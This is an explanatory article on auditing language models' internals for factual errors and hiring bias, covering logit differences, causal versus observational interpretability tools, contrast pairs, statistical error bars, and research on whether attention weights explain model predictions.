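# Auditing a language model for factual errors or bias with observational and causal interpretability tools

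## What does it mean to audit a model's internals for a named failure?

An audit of a language model's internals applies interpretability methods to a failure that somebody has already noticed, to find where in the neural network it comes from. Auditors mostly treat models as closed boxes, sending prompts and counting the bad answers. But anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) can also record the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and answer, or change them and let the rest of the computation run. Interpretability researchers develop methods for doing both.

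One complaint about a model might be that it names the wrong city when a user asks where a minor politician was born. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied a common version of this, in which a model is asked about a person it has no facts about and either declines to answer or makes something up. Another complaint might be that a model screening CVs recommends one group for interview more often than another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured race and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

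Each complaint describes a failure mode, meaning a named, repeatable kind of bad output, defined precisely enough that an auditor can count its occurrences. Counting shows how often the failure happens, but not whether the model guessed the wrong city because it had no stored answer, recalled a wrong fact it had stored, or copied the city from earlier in the prompt. Each cause is likely to need a different remedy.

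### How a prompt becomes an answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the name "Dursley", which becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call a "feed-forward layer".

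At every token position the network keeps one running vector, the residual stream. The layers read from it and add to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what that layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what its MLP adds. Each of these vectors is an activation. The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

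Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The weights add up to one, and the head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads there:

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{l-1} W_{OV}$$

The learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head carries over, while other learned matrices determine the attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 2 models on questions about films, songs, cities and athletes. They found early heads that gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads that carry facts about the named thing from there to the end of the prompt. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector back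 to the stream in proportion to its activation.

After the final layer $L$, the network multiplies the residual stream at the last position $n$ by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full:

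$$z = h_n^{L} W_U = h_n^{0} W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_n^{l} W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_n^{l} W_U$$

Suppose the politician was born in Turin and the model answers "Milan", and suppose each city is a single token. The number to watch is the logit difference, the score for one candidate token minus the score for the other:

$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{Turin}} - z_{\text{Milan}} = h_n^{L} \cdot (u_{\text{Turin}} - u_{\text{Milan}})$$

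where $u_w$ is the column of $W_U$ that belongs to token $w$. The bracket is a fixed direction, which *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation, calls the "logit difference direction". Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so the logit difference also equals the logarithm of their ratio, and a value of −2 means that "Milan" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Turin". In the hiring case the auditor takes the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" on each of two CVs, and the failure is the gap between the two results.

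The logit difference between the right and wrong answers measures an edit's effect more consistently than the probability of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the same two-logit increase can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started, while the logit difference changes by the same amount in either case. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that favours all cities equally, which helps an auditor find out why the model chose one city over another. However, it rises equally whether the right answer gains or the wrong answer loses, so an edit that only damages the model can look like a fix. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores as well.

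The sum measures only what each component adds directly to the final scores. A head in an early layer may add nothing in the Turin–Milan direction and still determine the answer, because later layers use its output. To find that indirect influence, the auditor has to change the head's output and see how the later layers and the final scores change.

### Observing and intervening

Observing a model's internals and changing them can lead to very different conclusions, as an invented example shows. An auditor asks a model for the birthplaces of 100 people. Fifty of them hardly appear in the training text, and the model gets 40 of those wrong. The other fifty are well known, and it gets 5 of those wrong. In a middle layer, the auditor finds a signal that is on for the obscure people and off for the famous ones. The signal predicts errors very well, since the model's error rate is 80% when it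 is on and 10% when it is off.

Now suppose that no later component reads this signal. The errors have another source: the training text said too little about these people for the network to retain the fact. The auditor forces the signal off in all 100 runs and gets the same 45 wrong answers as before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do(\cdot)$ marks a variable that somebody has set instead of merely observed,

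$$p(\text{wrong} \mid \text{off}) = 0.10 \qquad\text{but}\qquad p(\text{wrong} \mid do(\text{off})) = 0.45$$

Obscurity causes both the signal and the errors, and so the signal predicts errors without producing any.

Real networks can also contain information that they barely use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this in BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier can read each word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. Yet when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such classifiers exploit, in 2021, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. The study of unknown entities by Ferrando and colleagues contains both correlational and causal evidence. They found signals that predict incorrect answers, which is a correlation. They also found a signal that is active on unfamiliar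 names, and when they artificially increased it, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined to answer almost every question about unknown entities. This shows that the signal can cause the model to refuse, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one wrong city rather than another.

An observational tool reads activations or attention without changing them and yields correlations. A causal tool changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. Testing from outside can also be causal. An auditor who swaps the name on a CV and sees the recommendation flip has intervened on the prompt, and Joshi and colleagues classify such minimal pairs as interventions. She then knows that the name makes a difference, but not what route its effect takes through the network.

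### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl's hierarchy adds a third level to these two. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels the three levels "seeing", "doing" and "imagining". The corresponding questions are what a symptom indicates about a disease, whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and what would have happened if one had acted differently. Joshi and colleagues apply the hierarchy to interpretability and conclude that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. A 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues supports this rule. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports, they proved that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional or counterfactual questions, however much data is collected.

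Applied to the wrong birthplace, the levels look like this:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does an activation in layer 12 vary with whether the answer is wrong? | Layer 12 carries information that predicts errors | Whether layer 12 has any part in producing them |
| Intervention | Does replacing that activation change the answers, on average over a set of prompts? | This replacement changes the error rate on these prompts | Whether other routes produce the error too, and whether the effect holds on other prompts |
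| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, would "Turin" have come out if the activation had been different? | The change would have corrected this answer | Whether it would correct any other |

Joshi and colleagues consider the third level largely out of reach. They argue that a counterfactual needs a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes, and replacing an activation supplies only the change. But language models are an unusually favourable case. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a network's own computation graph can serve as its causal graph, and an auditor can run the identical prompt twice, whereas a doctor cannot repeat a patient's headache under identical conditions. Rerunning a prompt with one activation changed therefore seems to answer a counterfactual question about that activation's effect on the logits for that prompt.

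The objection is stronger when the model samples its text at random, because a second run may differ by chance alone. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) addresses this by inferring the random noise behind a sentence the model has already produced, then reusing that noise in the altered model. The objection is strongest when the claim is about a concept. "Had the model known who this politician was" does not specify which activation to change, and many different edits could fit that description.

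Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allows. They rated claims partly by verb, counting "encodes" as strong even where the researchers may have meant little by it, so the figure measures loose wording more than false findings. Loose wording can still mislead people who read an audit, because someone told that a hiring system "encodes gender" may wrongly conclude that it decides by gender.

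### Four tools and the questions they answer

Attention inspection shows which earlier tokens a head draws on. The auditor reads the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, for instance from the end of the prompt to the candidate's name.

The auditor uses probing to find out whether the activations contain a piece of information. She trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict a property such as the candidate's gender from the activations at a given layer.

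Induction scoring can help an auditor judge whether a wrong answer might be copied from the prompt. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared in the text, the head makes "urs" more likely after the next "Mr D". A head's induction score is its average attention to that following token.

Auditors use activation patching to find where in the network the failure arises. They replace an activation in a base run with the matching activation from a source run and measure how the logit difference changes.

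Attention inspection, probing and induction scoring are observational methods, while patching intervenes on the model. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, sort attention patterns, probes and patching in the same way. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the two kinds of method different roles, with observation generating hypotheses and intervention testing them. However, Heimersheim and Nanda say researchers also use patching to explore, sweeping it across layers and positions to see which parts matter before they have any hypothesis to confirm.

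### A named failure and an open search

A targeted audit begins with a failure mode, a way to measure it, and contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two prompts that differ in one respect and on which the model behaves differently or should behave alike. The auditor settles all of this before looking at any activations, then asks which activations account for the difference in output. This takes only a small part of what much interpretability research aims for, which Bereska and Gavves describe as a complete specification of what a network computes, ideally as explicit as pseudocode.

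In an open search, the researcher has no specific complaint to investigate and looks through the model's internals for anything that might indicate misbehaviour. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many learned directions, or features, each active on few inputs. Someone then labels the features in words. Rai and colleagues make a similar distinction between targeted and open-ended studies of features. Their worked examples use probing for targeted studies and sparse autoencoders for open-ended ones.

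With a named failure, the auditor can test a suspected activation by changing it and checking whether the logit difference moves. A feature labelled "dishonesty" comes with no such test. The usual substitute is to score an automatically written description of the feature, which is weak evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure. With many thousands of features to search, some will also match almost any behaviour by chance.

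However, the auditor learns only about the difference she built into her prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads. This finds the components that identify the leader but misses those that would act the same for both, such as any that make the answer a country. Likewise, pairs of CVs that vary only the candidate's name don't test for bias triggered by other signs of race. Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer race from a college affiliation such as Morehouse, where most students are Black, and become biased on CVs that give no other hint of it.

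## How is a complaint about errors or bias turned into a measurable contrast?

"The model gets birthplaces wrong" is too vague to measure. The auditor has to decide which people to ask about, how to word the questions, and which answers count as wrong. If the right answer is Turin, she needs a rule for scoring "Piedmont" and another for "I don't know".

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They sampled eight answers to each question and scored it as

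$$g = \frac{c}{c + i}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers and $i$ the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and half-right answers drop out, so a model that declines seven times and errs once scores zero, the same as a model that errs eight times. Such answers made up less than 5% of their data, but the rule would matter for a model that often declines. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. Only 35% of the papers they audited, all with that word in the title, define it that way.

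For the hiring complaint, the auditor could use prompts like those an employer would write and count the CVs that get a "Yes" under one name and a "No" under another.

### Counting with error bars

Users' complaints can supply examples of a failure but not its rate, because few people write in about a correct answer. For a rate, the auditor needs a sample chosen without regard to the answers. Say she asks about 100 politicians and the model gets 45 wrong. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

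$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.45$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%. Asking about each politician in ten wordings would not give 1,000 independent cases, since answers about the same person tend to go wrong together. Statisticians correct for this with clustered standard errors.

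*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that question-and-answer tests rarely report confidence intervals. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for computing them. It also reanalyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant.

The hiring test has an advantage here, because each CV appears under both names. Suppose 200 CVs get 112 interviews under name A and 100 under name B, a gap of six points. The model changes its decision on 30 of them, 21 times in favour of A and 9 times in favour of B. With $b = 21$ and $c = 9$, the standard error of the gap is

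$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

so the gap is six points, give or take 5.3. Had she treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the margin would have been nearly ten points, and she could not have ruled out chance.

### Does the failure survive rewording?

Kim and colleagues asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for how the model picks its words. They labelled an error a "semantic illusion" if any attempt produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every attempt produced a confident wrong answer. Questions that the model never got right but sometimes answered with "I don't know" went into a separate group. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30.

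One right answer across all the wordings is an easy standard to meet, though. If a model guesses correctly 5% of the time and its guesses are independent, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one right in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding wordings can change an error's label from confabulation to illusion but never the reverse. It seems safer to record the share of wordings that produce a right answer.

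Calderon and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. They compared average performance across many facts, which can stay level even when rephrasing makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. An auditor investigating one wrong birthplace therefore can't rely on that average.

### Building the pairs

Two wordings of the same question form a contrast pair if the model answers one correctly but not the other. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes a more systematic method. The researcher selects questions that the model consistently answers correctly, alters the wording slightly or adds a distraction, and keeps the cases where the model now answers incorrectly.

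Prompts that differ in only one respect are hard to write. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) gave eight models a false claim, either alone or inside a routine task. When the claim was inside a task, the models stopped correcting it in 19.3% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the model. In 134 matched pairs, the internal activations for the two versions diverged in the middle layers. But only one prompt in each pair contains a task, so the divergence may reflect the task rather than the missing correction. A tighter comparison would place claims that the model does correct inside the same task.

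A name on a CV raises the same problem because it can suggest age and class as well as race and gender. The auditor therefore needs several names per group, as well as pairs of names from the same group, to see how much the score changes when any name is swapped. A program can generate these edits in bulk. Names with the same number of tokens work best because they keep every later word at the same position in both prompts.

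### Choosing the two tokens

The hiring audit already has two tokens to compare, "Yes" and "No". For a false fact, the auditor compares the wrong token the model produced with the first token of the correct answer. If both answers start with the same token, as "San Diego" and "San Francisco" do, the auditor adds "San" to the prompt and measures at the next position.

A name that spans several tokens is commonly measured at its first token, as in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026). *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this convention. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty was highest at the first answer token, and uncertainty at that token predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as the average over the whole answer. Supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of errors on multi-token answers, depending on the model.

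That work covers only short answers. In longer outputs there may still be one position that matters. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines web-browsing agents that try to use page elements that don't exist, and measures at the point where the agent fills in the element's name. If there is no such point, the auditor can compare a whole wrong answer $a$ with a whole right answer $b$, given the prompt $x$:

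$$\log\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(b_t \mid x, b_{<t})$$

Adding up the terms tends to penalise the longer answer, which has more of them. The auditor can also turn the claim into a multiple-choice question, but that tests a different ability. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick out the right answer from a set of options when they could not produce it.

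### The rival explanations

| Complaint | Explanation | What the outputs would show |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The model never stored the fact | Wrong in every wording, even in text like its training data |
| False fact | Stored but not retrieved | Right in some wordings, after a hint, or with time to reason |
| False fact | Overridden by the prompt | Right when the question stands alone, wrong with the surrounding text |
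| False fact | Retrieved, then suppressed in late layers | No distinctive pattern |
| Bias | The model does not represent the attribute | No gap between groups |
| Bias | Represented but unused | No gap between groups |
| Bias | Represented and used | A gap that persists across many names and CVs |

Calderon and colleagues tested for missing facts by showing a model the Wikipedia text up to the answer and asking it to continue. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without extra reasoning, they still could not recall about a quarter to a third of them. The test of recall was strict, since a model had to give mostly correct answers to each of four questions about a fact. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Missing knowledge still matters, because outsiders can't inspect the weights of those two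 models, and Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public, lacked 23% of the facts. Models are presumably even more likely to lack facts about a minor politician who has no Wikipedia page.

A correct answer after a hint is weak evidence that a model had stored the answer, because the hint also narrows the options. Someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore also gave four models wrong first tokens, matched to the correct ones by type of answer and by the probability the model had assigned them. The models continued more confidently from the correct token than from the wrong one on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. They seem to store some information about many of these answers, but the information in the hint probably explains part of the improvement.

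To test for an override, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) compares the model's answer to the bare question with its answer when the prompt includes contradictory text. Irrelevant text can also change the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which adding an unrelated passage made six models stop giving a learned answer in over 60% of cases. The auditor should therefore test an irrelevant passage of similar length as a control before attributing the change to the contradiction.

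Late suppression is the explanation that most requires looking inside the model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies models that miscount the letters in words. Probes could read the correct count from the activations, but the last layers lowered its probability, with the final MLP alone removing about 7.5% of it. Recalling facts is a different task from counting letters, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for the same pattern in factual errors by checking whether the correct first token is readable in the middle of the network before another token becomes the top prediction.

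For bias, two of the three explanations predict the same outputs. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will treat the CVs alike, and so will a model that can but ignores the difference. Only the second might start to discriminate under a different prompt. The average gap may also be zero even though the model uses the attribute, if doing so helps a group on some CVs and hurts it on others. When there is a gap, another property of the names, such as how common they are, may be the cause.

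### How many failures yield a clean pair?

Most interpretability studies use prompts written to suit the method. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 926 failures of small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on four standard benchmarks, and looked for pairs of tokens that would explain the failures.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Share with a clean pair |
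|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

The paper defines the wrong token as the earliest one at which the output leaves a correct path. Four other language models each proposed a candidate, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with a reported breakdown, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87–89% of cases, but on the exact token in only 56–74%. This gap matters because a logit difference is measured at one exact position.

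Tan and colleagues chose as the right token the highest-ranked of the model's top ten alternatives that would correct the output. If none did, they looked at a larger model's top ten, and then chose a token by hand. With the new token in place, the model had to go on to a correct result. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the right token's by more than one, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

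The recovery criterion removed the most cases, about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the annotators also often couldn't settle on a first wrong token. The percentages in the table imply 196 usable cases, or 21% of the total, but the paper's counts are not entirely consistent. One appendix lists 21 clean IFEval cases, while the percentage implies 55.

Tan and colleagues then used contrastive attribution, which divides the logit difference $\Delta\ell$ (here wrong minus right) among the input tokens and internal activations. Each activation $h$ gets a relevance of roughly

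$$R \approx h \odot \frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial h}$$

that is, its value times the sensitivity of $\Delta\ell$ to it, with special rules for computing the gradient. Positive relevance favours the wrong token. In one IFEval case, a user asks for a Shakespearean travel plan with no commas and the 0.6B model writes a comma after "golden halls". The word "commas" in the request had failed to count against the comma, whereas in the 4B model it clearly did.

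On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the annotators could see a reason for most clean failures from the input tokens alone, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. Many of the MATH failures stayed unexplained even after the annotators traced relevance through the layers. In one, the model chose the wrong digit when computing 1.0175 to the 20th power, an error that no word in the prompt explains.

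These explanations depend on human judgement. Before the two annotators discussed their categories, they agreed on whether attribution explained a failure in only 47–71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 88% of 34 coding cases (interval 73–95%). A test on 60 failures gives firmer support, because hiding the highest-scoring input tokens, 1.7 on average, made the model drop its wrong token every time. This shows that the tokens mattered, but not that the model would have answered correctly without them.

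Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the same IFEval cases. Relevance shifted towards the right token, which they take as evidence of genuine improvement. However, relevance scores are roughly shares of the logit difference, so they would tend to shift this way whenever the larger model gives the right token a higher logit, whatever the cause.

The clean fifth is also not a random sample of the failures. A failure is included only if changing one token puts the model back on a correct path. This favours failures where the model nearly had the answer and excludes many where it lacked the knowledge or made several mistakes. Suppose an auditor can study 20% of the failures and finds that 70% of those come from ignoring part of the prompt. The true share among all failures could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others have that cause, to 94%, if all of them do. She should therefore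 report how many cases she dropped at each step, and why.

The hiring audit loses far fewer cases because the model gives every CV a score for both "Yes" and "No", whichever answer it outputs, so the auditor can keep the whole sample. She faces the same problem only if the model writes out an assessment of each candidate, because then she has to find the word where two assessments diverge.

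## What can attention patterns show about a failure?

An attention pattern is the set of weights that one head gives to the tokens of a prompt. Software can draw it as a heatmap over the text. If a model says that a politician born in Turin was born in Milan, the heatmap might show a late head putting most of its weight on the politician's surname, but the weights alone can't establish that the surname produced the answer.

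### Weight, content and effect

At position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream. It also computes a key vector $k_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weight depends on how well the two match:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. What the head takes from position $j$ is a different vector, the value vector $v_j = h_j W_{OV}$. (Many papers split $W_{OV}$ into two matrices and use "value vector" for the result of the first.)

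The heatmap shows only $\alpha_{ij}$. The head actually moves the weighted vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, often called its contribution. At the last position $n$, the direct effect of that vector on the choice between the two cities is

$$\alpha_{nj}\, v_j \cdot (u_{\text{Turin}} - u_{\text{Milan}})$$

again leaving out layer normalisation, and any indirect effect through later layers.

Suppose a head at the end of the prompt reads from only two tokens, a start-of-text marker and the surname. The vectors below are invented and have two entries each. The Turin-minus-Milan direction is (2, 1).

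| Token | Weight | Value vector | Vector moved | Length | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Surname | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The marker gets nine times as much attention, but the vector moved from the surname is more than five times as long. A long vector may still have no direct effect on the logit difference. If the direction were (4, −3), the surname would add 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

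Real models often put large attention weights on a start marker. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes attention sinks, which are tokens that carry little meaning but draw heavy attention from later positions. A head's weights must add up to one even when no token holds useful information. Weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output, and the paper cites a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues that found small value vectors at sinks.

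Sinks also distort the rest of the heatmap. If a sink's share falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the total weight on all other tokens doubles, even if the proportions among them stay the same. An auditor comparing two prompts should therefore check whether the surname's weight rose relative to that of the other words or only because the sink's weight fell.

### Weak attention and wrong answers

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of attention during factual errors. It treats a factual question as a set of constraints that the answer must meet. The question of when the basketball player Michael Jordan was born has one constraint, his name, while a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the dates. The study tested Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, now several generations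 old, on over 40,000 such prompts in ten datasets.

For each head, they recorded the attention weight from the prompt's last token to the tokens of each constraint. If a name had several tokens, they took the largest weight. This matters for a player like Kelly Oubre Jr., because most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.".

Attention to the constraint tended to be weaker when the answer was wrong. To see how well this predicted errors, they trained a probe on the weights from all heads and layers. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so that guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they also scored the probability that the model gave its own answer ("confidence") and, where they had the data, the popularity of the person or thing in question. These are the results for the 70B model on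 questions with one constraint:

| Question | Attention | Confidence | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Film's director | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | – |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Organisation's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |

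Attention did about as well as confidence overall, but confidence is much easier to obtain, so an auditor who only wants to flag doubtful answers has little reason to use attention. The attention probe can also estimate which of two constraints an answer violates, and in the two smaller models it worked about as well on most datasets with only the first half of the layers as with all of them.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained the probe on the lengths of the moved vectors instead of the weights. On questions with one constraint, the two versions' scores never differed by more than 0.05. The two-token example still applies to someone reading a heatmap by eye, who can't correct for heads that move only short vectors. A trained probe can learn to discount those heads because it gives each head its own coefficient.

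The correlation doesn't settle whether weak attention causes the error. The model may have stored the politician's birthplace, but no head retrieved it from his name. Or it may never have learned the fact, in which case the early layers wrote little at his name, the later heads found little there to match, and the answer would have been wrong wherever they attended. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. Attention predicted errors better than popularity did, so popularity isn't the whole explanation, but their measure of popularity (the number of links on a Wikidata page) is only a rough proxy for how often a name appears in training text. A direct test, which they leave to future work, would increase the attention to the name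 and check whether the answer improves.

### Strong attention and wrong answers

Some errors depend heavily on the name in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago and uses that association to answer a question about his birthplace. A model could make the same error about a politician who was born in Turin but made his career in Milan.

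Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 questions, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Of the 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated. Among the most popular subjects, the share was about 29% (14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors).

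Existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.86–0.93 on the other errors but only 0.48–0.69 on the associated ones. If auditors take strong attention to the name as a sign that the model recalled the right fact, they will therefore miss many associated errors, especially about famous people.

The finding is partly circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. They selected associated errors for their dependence on attention to the name, so we would expect attention to matter for them. They point to a second intervention, corrupting the activations at the name itself, which also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. But the name can influence the last token only through attention, so the two interventions overlap. A better check is the size of the activations at the name, which they didn't use in the sorting. It was about the same for associated errors as for correct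 answers, and around 5% smaller in the middle layers for the other errors.

### Newer detectors

Researchers have since built detectors from other parts of the attention pattern. *AggTruth* (2025) checks answers that should be based on a supplied passage, using only the attention from generated tokens to that passage. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) combines attention with activations in a graph whose nodes are tokens, and reports better results than other leading methods.

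Binkowski and colleagues instead used very little of the attention pattern. For each head, they took the few tokens that receive the most attention on average from later tokens, and trained a classifier on those averages. In tests on four models and seven datasets, this method outperformed the six other attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations, usually by less than 2%, with AUROCs of about 0.76 to 0.90.

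The classifier seemed to rely mostly on sinks with large value vectors, so an auditor should check the length of a sink's value vector before dismissing the sink as empty. Binkowski and colleagues describe their signal as correlational and say that only interventions could show whether sinks contribute to errors. For now, an auditor could use such a classifier to choose which answers to examine, if she has enough labelled answers to train it.

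### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a prediction. The networks they studied were much simpler than today's language models. A recurrent network read the text word by word, and a single attention layer then combined the results into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention showed which words were responsible for a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation with gradients, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

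"Attention is not Explanation" also tested the effect of changing the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. A search also often found very different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the altered ones on "was", but the network gave the same probability that the review was negative. One exception was a network that detected diabetes from patients' notes. Changing its attention weights affected the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

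Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the altered attention weights by hand, separately for each text, and that no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, the second network performed as well as the original, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906 against 0.902. Its attention differed substantially from the original's, but less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

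They then tested whether the weights were useful elsewhere, by giving them to a simple network that sees each word in isolation.

| Weights given to the simple network | F1 on film reviews | F1 on diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the imitating network | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original attention weights contain information about which words matter. Two further tests qualify Jain and Wallace's results. On three of the six datasets, making all the weights equal barely reduced accuracy, so it is unsurprising that altering them did not change the predictions there. On some diabetes records, retraining the network from a different random start changed the attention weights considerably.

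However, Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlation between attention weights and other importance measures convincing, and they confirmed that very different weights can support the same predictions on some tasks. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. An audit needs a faithful explanation, and neither side showed that an attention heatmap provides one.

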